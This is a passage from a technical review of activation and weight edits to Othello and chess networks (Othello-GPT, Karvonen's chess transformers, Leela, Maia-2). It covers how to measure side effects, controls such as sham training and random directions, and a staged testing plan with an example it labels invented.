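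Averaged over 50 games, the edit worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Hazineh and colleagues suspect that late in the game the network relies on simpler patterns and no longer needs the board. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 on, the right moves increasingly appeared at an earlier layer than the full board. Yet their own edits still worked in late positions. The network most likely uses both the board and simpler patterns, as Beckmann and Queloz also conclude from these experiments in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A tester should therefore report results by stage of the game, because an edit that works at move 20 may have less effect at move 50.

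### Measuring the side effects

The error count combines two kinds of failure. The edit may not have gone far enough, or it may have changed moves unrelated to the edited disc. The rules of the game can be used to separate these failures, because each move belongs to one of four groups.

| Legal on the original board | Legal on the altered board | What the prediction should do | A failure means |
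|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Appear | Incomplete edit |
| Yes | No | Disappear | Incomplete edit |
| Yes | Yes | Stay | Side effect |
| No | No | Stay out | Side effect |

The top-$N$ list is a poor basis for this split. Suppose moves A, B and C are legal on the original board, but only B and C are legal on the altered one. If the edit fails completely, the network's top two moves may still be A and B. C then counts as missing, which looks like a side effect even though the edit did not affect C. Comparing each move's probability with a fixed cutoff, such as half of $1/N$, is safer.

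*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes a test that keeps an altered board only if it is a legal position and has a different set of legal moves. This is sensible for checking whether an edit works, but boards discarded because their legal moves stay the same are also useful for measuring side effects. If flipping a disc should leave the legal moves unchanged, any change in the moves the network treats as legal is a side effect.

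Probe readings on the untouched squares provide a second measure. Let $q_s$ be the probability that the probe gives to the true content of square $s$ before the edit, and $q'_s$ the same probability afterwards. The average loss over the 63 squares other than the edited one, $s^*$, is

$$R = \frac{1}{63}\sum_{s \neq s^*}\left(q_s - q'_s\right)$$

Part of this loss is predictable when the edit is linear. If $w$ is the probe's vector for a state of another square, adding $\alpha p$ changes the score for that state by $\alpha\,(w \cdot p)$. This side effect is zero only if $w$ and $p$ are at right angles. The same condition applies to the inputs in a weight edit. Suppose that adding a vector at each of four layers lowers the score for another square's correct state by 0.15 relative to the alternatives, and that the changes add up. If the probe had given the correct state a probability of 90%,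 that probability falls to 83%.

Neighbouring squares are a good place to look for overlap between probe vectors. Li and colleagues plotted their probes' vectors in three dimensions and found that vectors for adjacent squares tend to lie close together, forming a grid. Beckmann and Queloz saw this grid more clearly with linear probes. Such plots leave out most of the 512 dimensions, so they suggest where vectors may overlap but don't show by how much.

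Li and colleagues also tried to prevent side effects by adding a penalty for changing the probe's reading of the other squares, but it did not clearly help. The average error in this experiment was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 across nine penalty strengths, with no obvious trend. Because they judged the penalty by predicted moves, it may still have kept the readings of other squares steadier.

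### Switching off neurons that follow a rule

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, from November 2025, includes one of the few experiments with a control for side effects. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests on the board, to predict the neuron's activity. In layer 5, trees at most four tests deep described 913 of 2,048 neurons well. Some of these neurons are active when a particular line of discs makes a move legal.

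For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two such lines, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly picked one as the target pattern and used the other as the control, then set the neurons that respond to the target to zero. In 500 test games, they compared positions that contained only the target pattern with positions that contained only the control.

| Effect on the legal move | Target pattern | Control pattern |
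|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability, all 60 squares | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| Average fall in probability, 48 outer squares | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability, 48 outer squares | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

How selective the intervention looks depends on the measure. On the outer squares, a move's probability fell almost to zero ten times as often for the target pattern as for the control, but control moves, which should have been unaffected, still lost half as much probability on average as target moves. The intervention was less selective near the centre of the board, probably because the network handles those squares with more shared neurons.

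The usual legality test would have missed most of this. After the intervention, no illegal move was among the top $N$ in 99.4% of target cases and 99.7% of control cases. A legal move starts with a probability of about $1/N$ and an illegal one with almost none, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above the illegal ones. In one example, the legal move ended up only about 1.4 times as probable as the illegal moves, and the prediction still passed the test.

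The target neurons also accounted for only part of the ability. Even on the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of target cases. Other parts of the network must help to recognise the same pattern, which makes it hard to remove one faulty rule by switching off a few neurons.

### Erasing a chess piece

Chess is a harder test because there are more kinds of piece and the training games came from people trying to win. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million Lichess games to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. Linear probes identified a square's contents correctly 99.1% of the time in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger one.

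Karvonen tested the edit on 5,000 boards. On each, he found a piece that the network was about to move and erased it by subtracting the probe's vector for that piece on that square. For example, he removed a pawn on c2 by subtracting the "my pawn" vector for c2. The written record still contained the piece. He then sampled five moves from the network's move probabilities and checked them against the board with and without the piece.

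| Network | Edit | Legal without the piece | Legal with the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers | Piece erased | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers | None | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers | Piece erased | 90.4% | 81.8% |

The unedited networks score only about 41% on the altered board because they often move the missing piece. Some of the fall from 99.9% to 85.4% in the last column is an intended effect of the edit rather than damage. Once the pawn on c2 is gone, for example, a queen can move to c2, which is illegal on the original board. After the edit, 92.0% of the larger network's moves are legal on the altered board and 85.4% on the original, so at least 6.6% are legal only without the piece.

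The collateral damage is among the remaining 8.0% of moves, which were illegal on the altered board. These include moves by the erased piece, which mean the edit was incomplete, and illegal moves by other pieces, which would be side effects. The published rates don't separate the two. The unedited network makes an illegal move only about once in a thousand moves on the unaltered board, so if even a small share of the 8.0% were side effects, that would be a large increase.

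One example suggests that the edits had side effects. After Karvonen erased the pawn on c2, the probe no longer detected it there, but its readings for the other pawns had become less distinct. The "my pawn" vectors for different squares may share a common part, so subtracting one weakens the others. A single example can't show how often this happens, and less distinct readings need not lead to illegal moves.

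The results depended strongly on where Karvonen made the edit. The smaller network's 90.4% came from editing four layers with unit vectors multiplied by 1.5. Edits at a single layer needed larger multipliers and gave the following results.

| Layer edited | Legal without the piece | Difference from no edit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.7% | −33.3 points |
| Second | 23.0% | −18.0 points |
| Third | 47.6% | +6.6 points |
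| Fourth | 73.4% | +32.4 points |
| Fifth | 85.5% | +44.5 points |
| Sixth | 77.2% | +36.2 points |
| Seventh | 56.8% | +15.8 points |
| Eighth | 42.5% | +1.5 points |

A large enough edit at the fifth layer therefore persisted through the later layers almost as well as the repeated edit. The edit made hardly any difference at the last layer, but it left the network far worse than no edit when made at the first. It must have damaged the network there, because an ineffective edit would have left the rate near 41%.

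Karvonen also tried different edit sizes for each move, and about 98% of the time he found a size that led to a legal move. He calls this an estimate of the upper bound, because it requires checking the network's moves before choosing the size. When he instead set the size automatically, so that the probe's score for the piece always fell to the same value, the result was one or two percentage points worse than with a fixed multiplier.

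### Whether a changed reading means changed play

A probe can confirm that an edit changed the activations as intended, but not that the network's moves will change to match. In the last two layers of Othello-GPT, Hazineh and colleagues' linear probes read 99.5% of squares correctly, yet edits there had no visible effect on the predicted moves. They think the network has already used the board by then, so the board information in those layers no longer affects the move. In a one-layer network that predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, a probe could also read much of the board, but editing that board did not change the moves as expected.

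Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found a similar gap by changing the rules of Othello. They trained networks of the same design on the standard game and on three simpler versions. One version let players place a disc next to any of their own, one stopped trapped discs from flipping, and one did both. Probes could read the board in every version, but each simplification made edits less effective, even in a version where the legal moves still depended on the full board.

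One of the edits makes the smallest change to the activations that gives the linear probe the target reading on all 64 squares. Measured by that probe, the edit succeeds completely and has no side effects, whatever the network then plays. Checking the edit with the same probe is therefore close to circular. A separately trained probe is a better check on the activations, and only the predicted moves can show whether play has changed.

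Unchanged board readings are also weak evidence that an edit is safe, because a board probe reads only the contents of squares. The activations carry other information, such as which discs have just flipped. In Karvonen's networks, they also include an estimate of the players' skill, which he edited in a separate experiment. An edit could disturb any of this without changing the board reading.

Legality tests can also miss side effects that make a network play worse, which matters more in networks that play to win. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games between people and measured how much changing each square affected its top move. The important squares were almost always those that made the move legal in the network trained on random games, but many other squares mattered too in the second network. A side effect on one of those other squares could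 lead the network to choose a worse move while all the moves it predicts remain legal.

Karvonen's experiment could be extended to measure this, because Stockfish can evaluate the board with the piece missing. A tester would calculate how much winning percentage each of the edited network's legal moves loses relative to the best move, then compare the average with the unedited network's average loss on real boards where the same kind of piece is missing.

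## Editing concepts and skill in chess networks

An edit can also change how much weight a network gives to considerations such as safety, without changing how it represents the board. Leela chooses only among legal moves, so a tester has to judge such an edit by how well the network plays. Sandmann and colleagues made Leela play less cautiously and tested it on puzzles. Karvonen changed how skillfully his networks play and tested them in games.

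### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues read a policy from each of Leela's 15 layers and found puzzles that an intermediate layer solves but the final output gets wrong. They call these *forgotten puzzles* and also found them in several other Leela networks.

They collected 8,648 puzzles, using the filters that Jenner and colleagues designed to find tactics that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves of the solution had been played. Leela can therefore finish these puzzles, but it gets the first move wrong.

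The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate. Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles. It usually switches away from the correct move very late, since 63.4% of the puzzles are still solved after the last attention step. Only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, remains at that point.

### Evidence that look-ahead still works

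Leela might miss these moves because it fails to look ahead. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated three experiments that Jenner and colleagues had run on puzzles Leela solves.

- They replaced the activations of one square with those from a slightly altered position. The square where the player's second move lands had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move, as it does in solved puzzles.
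- They cut one link in an attention head, which carries information from that square to the square where the first move lands. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, this had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. In one mate in two, it lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.
- They trained probes to predict the player's second move from the activations. The probes were right up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

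Leela evidently represents the continuation in many of these positions. But intermediate layers also favour aggressive moves, so some may pick the right sacrifice without looking ahead. The researchers ran a stricter test on 2,068 puzzles where they had detected look-ahead and where the second-to-last layer ranked the correct move first. Cutting the single link removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting all the head's other links did so in 9.8%. The 29.9% is a minimum, because the information can also travel by other routes. The test does not show how many forgotten puzzles the intermediate layers solve by looking ahead.

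### From a preference to a vector

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers override the solution because safe moves are usually right in the games Leela learned from. They measured each layer's preferences with the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. For a term $c$ and a position $s$, the preference is the average change in $c$ when the policy picks the move:

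$$\Delta c = \sum_m p_m\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability of move $m$, and $s_m$ is the position after it. Suppose that $c$ measures the player's safety from threats, and that a sacrifice lowers it by 0.4 while a quiet move raises it by 0.2. A policy that gives each move a 50% probability has a preference of −0.1, and one that gives the quiet move 90% has a preference of 0.14.

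On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the late layers put more and more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking. This trend fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the preference causes the forgetting, so the researchers edited the preference and checked the effect on the puzzles.

1. They calculated the gradient of the full network's $\Delta c$ with respect to the activations after one layer. It points in the direction that raises the preference fastest.
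2. They averaged the gradient over 10,000 positions from engine games and over all 64 squares. This gave a list of 768 numbers, which they scaled to length 1. Call it $v$.
3. They added a multiple of $v$ to the activations $h$ of every square:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v$$

The factor $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ reduces the influence of the chosen kind of safety on the network's output.

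The calculation of $v$ used no puzzles. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with $\alpha = -0.5$. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 13 is the second to last. At this setting, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation vector, which is a large change. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so an edit this large may alter much more than the preference it was derived from.

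### Gains and losses on puzzles

The edit raised the solve rate on the 10,000 general puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed. McNemar's statistic is about 235, so the net gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The published percentages also allow a breakdown by whether the original network solved each puzzle.

| Puzzles in the general set | Approximate number | Solved after the edit |
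|---|---|---|
| Solved by the original network | 8,860 | 98.5% |
| Forgotten | 450 | 62.4% |
| Never solved at any layer | 690 | 34.4% |

About 280 of the newly solved puzzles were forgotten ones, where late layers had overridden an earlier layer's solution. No layer had solved about 240 others, so the edit must do more than uncover overridden solutions. It makes the network more likely to play forcing moves, which are often right in puzzles. The damage is small by comparison, as the network now fails about 1.5% of the puzzles it used to solve (95% interval 1.2% to 1.7%).

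On the larger collection of forgotten puzzles, the same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,595 that were not also in the general set. The rate is probably higher there because the filters kept only puzzles in which Leela already played the later moves correctly. The researchers had chosen the setting on the general puzzles, so this collection was held out. However, it can measure only gains, because the original network had failed every puzzle in it.

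Sandmann and colleagues also used each of their 200 random splits of the puzzles to select the concept and layer along with the strength. They selected the opponent's threats at layer 13 in 180 of the splits, and the average held-out solve rate was 92.3%, almost the same as for the highlighted edit. Very little of the gain therefore comes from picking the best of many settings.

Two edits with similar solve rates can do different amounts of damage. Increasing the weight on the opponent's king vulnerability at layer 2 gave a solve rate of 92.1%, but the network then failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved, 44% more than after the edit at layer 13.

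The results support the idea that a preference for safety causes much of the forgetting, and random directions of the same length did not produce a comparable improvement. The vector may instead simply promote captures and checks. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues tested how well each Stockfish term separates such moves from others, and found that terms that separated them better tended to recover more puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. The term for the opponent's threats recovered more puzzles than this relationship predicts, so promoting forcing moves probably explains only part of the effect.

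### The effect on general strength is unknown

Sandmann and colleagues tested the edited network only on puzzles. Their tournament and Lichess games used policies read from the unedited network, and they report no test of the edit on quiet positions. Because puzzles favour sacrifices, the gain of almost four points doesn't show that Leela would win more games.

There is some reason to expect the edit to weaken the network. The full network is 598 Elo stronger than the policy read one layer earlier, so the last layer is valuable in ordinary positions, and the edit works largely by changing what that layer does. But removing a real blind spot for sacrifices should win some games. A match at one visit would show which effect is larger, and a test on quiet positions would show whether the edited network gives up sound moves for doubtful attacks.

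### How search changes the cost

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether Leela's late layers were doing what they were trained to do by running the self-play search, whose visits the policy learns to imitate, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the policy towards the solution, which suggests that such positions were too rare in self-play for the network to learn the exception. Further training on them is thus a plausible alternative to the activation edit.

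Another experiment compared the normal engine with one that took its policy from the second-to-last layer but used the same value output. The table shows how often each engine played the solution's first move.

| Puzzles | Policy read from | 1 visit | 8 visits | 32 visits | 128 visits | 800 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Forgotten | Layer before | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
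| Solved | Final layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100.0% |
| Solved | Layer before | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% |

With the final layer, the engine needs more search to solve forgotten puzzles. It takes 32 visits to do slightly better than the earlier policy does with eight. On solved puzzles, the final layer helps, mostly when the engine has very few visits.

Bypassing the final layer can be seen as a crude correction, and the table can be used to estimate how much it would reduce accuracy. Forgotten puzzles make up about 4.5% of the general set and solved ones 88.6%. If the rates in the table applied there, bypassing the layer would lower the share of correct first moves by about 19 percentage points at one visit and 0.3 at eight, and would make almost no difference at 32. The estimate is rough because the forgotten and solved puzzles in the table passed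 filters that the general set did not.

Search might not compensate for errors from the safety edit as easily as for errors from the crude correction. The crude correction left the value output unchanged, so search could still evaluate a good position correctly after trying a move. The safety edit changes activations that the value output also uses. If the edited network underestimates the danger in some positions, it may choose a bad attack and then misjudge the resulting position, so more visits would help less. The search experiment did not include the edited network.

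### Raising and lowering a network's skill

Karvonen tested an activation edit in matches. His networks learned from human games, so they have to predict the moves of weak players as well as strong ones. A linear probe on the larger network's activations classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

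A skill vector can edit the network's estimate of skill. This vector is the network's average activations between turns 25 and 35 over 2,000 games by strong players, minus the same average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding a multiple of it at several layers raises the network's apparent skill, and subtracting one lowers it. This vector worked better than one taken from the probe.

He added the vector to a bias, a constant that each layer adds to its output. The edit then acts at every character of the game record and needs no extra computation. A bias is one of the network's weights, so saving the new value would make the edit permanent.

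The networks played 5,000 games in each setting against Stockfish at its lowest level, rated about 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the scores.

| Network | Start of the game | No edit | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers | Normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
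| 16 layers | After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers | After 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games that opened with 20 random moves, raising the skill added 232 Elo for the larger network and 155 for the smaller one. From the normal start, it added about 23 Elo for the larger network and 36 for the smaller, each with a margin of error of about 15. Karvonen suggests that a game with 20 random moves looks like one between weak players, so the network predicts weak moves from then on. In support of this, the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The gains in normal games may have been smaller because the average rating in the training data, 1690, was already above the networks' own level.

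If the target error is weak play after a strange opening, the normal games test for collateral damage. Scores in those games rose after the edit, so the matches give no sign that it reduced general strength against this opponent. The larger network also closed about half of the gap between its scores from random and normal starts. Weak prediction may not explain all of the remaining gap, since 20 random moves can leave a player in a lost position.

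Karvonen reports the best of the settings he tried, which could inflate the small gains in normal games if he chose the settings on the same games. He also tested the networks against only one opponent, Stockfish at its lowest level, and a stronger opponent might exploit weaknesses that it misses. More than 98% of an edited network's moves had to be legal. The unedited 16-layer network made 99.8% legal moves, so its rate of illegal moves could have risen almost tenfold and still met this requirement.

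### Steering with learned features

Researchers apply the safety and skill vectors with the same strength in every position. They can make narrower edits with *features* that a second network learns from the chess network's activations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of a few vectors chosen from a large dictionary. Many of these vectors are active only when something recognisable is on the board, such as an enemy knight.

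Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, used related tools to break down both the attention and feed-forward steps of BT4, another Leela network. They edit one feature at a time:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,a\,w$$

Here $w$ is the feature's vector and $a$ is its activation. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 removes the feature. The edit does nothing where $a$ is zero, so a tester can find out in advance which positions it will affect directly.

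The edit is narrower when the feature closely matches the target error. Lin and colleagues checked some features against rules about the board. A feature for enemy knights matched its rule perfectly. For a feature representing checkmate threats by the opponent's queen, the rule held in only 67% of the cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active in only 10% of the cases where the rule held. Removing such a feature could disturb unrelated positions while missing most of the intended ones.

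Lin and colleagues mainly used these edits to trace how the network chooses a move. In one position, White can give checkmate with a queen capture on h7, but the network gives that move only 28.8% and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. They traced this preference to features that overweight defensive duties connected with White's pawn on g2. The error resembles the override in forgotten puzzles, but here the analysis identifies a few features that a developer could try to correct separately.

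In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) measured how much such edits improve a network's moves. They studied Maia-2, which predicts the move a human of a given rating would play. They selected more than a million positions in which the model blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate on average at every rating setting, so the network still represented these concepts when it played badly.

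They then amplified features linked to the concept that mattered in each position. They also tried a different correction, training a separate copy of the network's final policy layer for each of 71 concepts. The table gives the share of best moves on held-out positions.

| Rating setting | Original | Random features | Relevant features | Retrained final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
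| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The feature edit helped most at the lowest setting and did no harm at the highest. However, Jiao and colleagues had selected all these positions because Maia-2 blunders in them at low ratings but recovers at higher ones. The results therefore give little evidence about positions in which it already played well at every rating. They also come from chosen positions rather than matches, so they don't measure general strength. Maia-2's task at low ratings is to imitate weak players, so its blunders there are not errors at that task.

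Jiao and colleagues tested each retrained copy on positions for the other concepts, which directly measures collateral damage. From the 1200–1399 setting upwards, the copies did worse on these positions, on average, than the original network. Each copy had trained only on positions for its own concept, without replay, and the damage occurred even though only the final layer had changed. The lowest setting probably showed no loss because the original network was so rarely right at that setting that its accuracy had little room to fall.

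A limited search of research preprints found no similar work on a Go network.

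## Controls, correction size and a complete test worked through

If a corrected network loses 5 Elo, the specific correction may be responsible, or any change of the same size may have caused a similar loss. A control makes a comparable change without the corrective content. The difference between the two results estimates the loss due to that particular correction.

### Controls for changed weights

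The control for fine-tuning is *sham training*. The developer starts from the original network and trains for the same number of steps, with the same learning rate and batch size, but replaces the corrective positions with ordinary ones. The ordinary positions should come from the same source as the replay data, because otherwise the comparison also reflects the difference in data source.

Tseng and colleagues did not do a sham run for their full repair of KataGo, so nobody can tell how much of the 115 Elo that KataGo lost came from the games against adversaries.

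A second control changes the weights at random. The developer measures how far the correction moved the weights of each layer, then adds random numbers of the same total length to the original weights. For a layer with $n$ weights, the second-order damage formula gives an expected loss of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|d|^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{n}$$

where $|d|$ is the length of the change and $\operatorname{tr}(H)/n$ is the average curvature over all directions. Training moves weights in directions that affect the output, where the curvature is usually above average. A random change of equal length will therefore tend to do less damage than even a well-made correction, so this control only gives a rough lower bound. For a rank-one edit, the random change should also have rank one.

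### Random activation directions

Sandmann and colleagues compared their Leela edits with 50 random directions, each scaled to length 1. They selected and scored these on split halves of the puzzles, as they did with the real concepts. Three of the four safety-related terms reached between 91.8% and 92.4% at their best layers. On average, the random directions did worse than both these terms and many concepts unrelated to safety, so the gain did not come merely from disturbing the network.

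This control was designed to test the gain. It is less informative about damage, because a solve rate combines newly solved and newly failed puzzles. Each random direction was also applied at its own best strength, which may have been lower than the safety edit's. A tester could apply all 50 directions at the safety edit's layer and strength and count the new failures for each. This would show how many of the edit's 129 newly failed puzzles any change of the same length would have caused.

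The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. The chance that an edit does more damage than all 50 by luck is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, found that 100 directions were too few for their language-model test because the smallest possible p-value, after correcting for three comparisons, was 3/101 (about 3%), above their 1% threshold. They used 320 instead.

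Edits of equal length can disturb a network by different amounts, because it reacts more strongly to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the length of each control until it changed the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount. In chess, a tester could match the policy divergence on ordinary positions. Controls of equal length show whether an edit disturbs ordinary positions more than a random edit does. Matching the divergence instead holds that disturbance fixed, which shows whether the gain on the target error requires this particular direction.

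Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used both kinds of control on four language models. At 109 chosen settings, the real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while all the controls had effects near zero.

A third kind of control uses the same examples as the edit but shuffles their labels before calculating the direction. Controls built from these examples need more care because they can still contain much of the intended edit. When Luo and colleagues shuffled the labels, a quarter of the resulting directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. In Leela's 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given vector.

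### Repeated runs and frozen choices

In further training, random numbers determine the order of the positions and the moves chosen in self-play, so the result varies with the *seed*, the number that starts the random generator. Developers can measure this variation by repeating both the correction and the sham training with several seeds. With five runs, the 95% margin for the average is 2.78 standard errors rather than 1.96, because five results give only a rough estimate of the spread. An activation edit calculated from fixed positions doesn't vary with the seed, but its random controls do.

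Training also produces many checkpoints, and the developer has to pick one. Suppose ten checkpoints are all 8 Elo weaker than the original, and each plays a separate match with a standard error of 5 Elo. The best of the ten results will average about −0.3 Elo. A developer who picks that checkpoint and reports its result from the same match will show almost no damage, although the true loss is still 8 Elo.

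Choosing by target success alone avoids this bias but can select a badly damaged network. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found language-model settings that scored within 3 percentage points of the best on a new task but differed sharply in how much the models forgot, in some cases catastrophically. The choice therefore also needs a measure of damage, taken on positions not used for the final report.

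For each model and behaviour, Raj considered only the strengths for which the confidence interval ruled out a loss above a set limit on three general tests, and chose the one with the largest gain. He then froze that setting and tested it on new questions.

| Limit on the loss | Settings that changed the model | Still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
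| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Nearly all the failures at the 1-point limit came from the general tests, since 23 of the 24 settings kept their intended effect. The tests may have been too small. If an edit changes 5% of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse, the margin of error is 1.1 points. Such an edit would fail a 1-point limit about half the time even though it does no net harm.

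The settings chosen at the 3-point limit also lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on school mathematics, which was not used to choose them. At least one test of a different kind should therefore be held out when choosing settings.

### Comparing methods at equal success

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) calls it trivial that a model forgets less if it changes less. A fair comparison between two methods therefore has to measure how much each one damages the network when both correct the target error equally well.

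The developer makes each correction at several sizes. For an activation edit, this means changing the strength $\alpha$. For fine-tuning, it means changing the number of steps, the learning rate or the share of corrective data. For a weight edit $d$, it means adding $\lambda d$ to the weights for different values of $\lambda$. The developer then plots each version as a point, with target success on the horizontal axis and playing strength lost on the vertical axis.

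One version beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation* (2026) applies this definition to forgetting old tasks and failing to learn new ones. The versions that no other version beats form the *Pareto frontier*. A method beats another over a range of target success if its frontier has a smaller loss throughout that range. If the frontiers cross, the better method depends on how much success the developer needs.

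Testing each method at only one correction size can give the wrong ranking. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced an earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning, but only when each method used the one learning rate at which it learned best. Across a range of learning rates, ordinary fine-tuning always had a version that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

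Another approach is to stop every run at the same level of success. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained small models on English, then on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Lower learning rates during the Spanish training caused less forgetting but needed more steps. In the two-weight chess example, halving the learning rate made no difference to collateral damage at equal success, so the example doesn't capture part of the benefit of lower rates in larger networks.

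Choosing versions from the frontier also favours lucky results. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained models with many settings, kept those within 2 accuracy points of the frontier and fitted a curve through them. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but the measured loss of any version chosen this way is probably too low, so that version needs a new test.

### Limits and the order of testing

The developer should set the acceptable loss before seeing any results, and run the tests that need the least compute first. The plan below is for a hypothetical chess network. The compute estimates assume 120 moves per game, counting both sides.

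| Test | Network evaluations | Limit | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 held-back target positions | 1,000 | At least 80% right | A correction that works only on its training positions |
| 1,200 nearby positions | 1,200 | Same-answer: at least 75% right; contrast and look-alike: a fall of less than 10 points | Severe over-reach |
| 10,000 general puzzles | About 25,000 | New failures below 2.5% of the puzzles solved before | Frequent new tactical errors |
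| 40,000 games at one visit | 4.8 million | A loss of less than 5 Elo | Broad damage to the policy |
| 8,000 games at 800 visits | About 770 million | A loss of less than 5 Elo | Broad damage that remains in normal play |

A correction passes a test only if the whole 95% interval satisfies the limit, and testing stops at the first failure. A correction that changes more than it should is then rejected after a few thousand evaluations instead of several hundred million. Adding tests does not raise the chance of accepting a harmful correction, because it must pass every test, but it does raise the chance of rejecting a harmless one. If a harmless correction passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time, it passes all five only 59% of the time.

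Controls need only repeat the tests in which the correction seems to have done harm.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A player with a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board can't win if the bishop can't attack the pawn's promotion square and the opposing king reaches that corner. The network doesn't recognise this, so in winning positions with up to seven pieces it often exchanges into this ending and gets only a draw. A tablebase shows which moves keep the win.

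The developers try fine-tuning with replay, and an activation edit that adds one vector at a late layer. They use 1,500 target positions to make the corrections and another 500 to compare correction sizes. At each size, the corrected network also plays 40,000 one-visit games against the original.

| Target success | Elo change, fine-tuning | Elo change, activation edit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4 | 0 |
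| 83% | −5 | −1 |
| 95% | −7 | −20 |

The curves cross, so neither method beats the other over the whole range. The developers choose the versions at 83%, where the activation edit looks better, and freeze them.

To build the nearby set, the developers change 400 of the corrected positions in three ways. Mirroring the board left to right keeps the answer the same. Moving the bishop to a square of the other colour creates a contrast position, in which the exchange wins. In the look-alikes, the bishop still has the wrong colour, but the opposing king is too far from the corner to save the draw. The developers replace any contrast position or look-alike in which the exchange is not the only winning move.

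They run the first four tests on both corrections, even after a failure, to see where the results differ. The original network solves 8,700 of the 10,000 general puzzles, none of which contain the target error. The figures for fine-tuning and sham training are averaged over five seeds, and those for random directions over 50 directions of the same length as the edit.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuning | Sham training | Activation edit | Random directions |
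|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back target, right | 21% | 84% | 21% | 83% | 21% |
| Held-back target, newly solved / newly failed | – | 640 / 8 | 12 / 11 | 632 / 15 | 9 / 10 |
| Same-answer, right | 20% | 83% | 20% | 81% | 20% |
| Contrast, right | 97% | 95% | 97% | 73% | 96% |
| Look-alike, right | 96% | 92% | 96% | 69% | 95% |
| General puzzles, newly solved / newly failed | – | 140 / 165 | 131 / 150 | 38 / 52 | 30 / 41 |
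| One-visit match, Elo | – | −4.6 ± 2.2 | −3.9 ± 2.2 | −0.8 ± 2.2 | −0.6 ± 2.2 |

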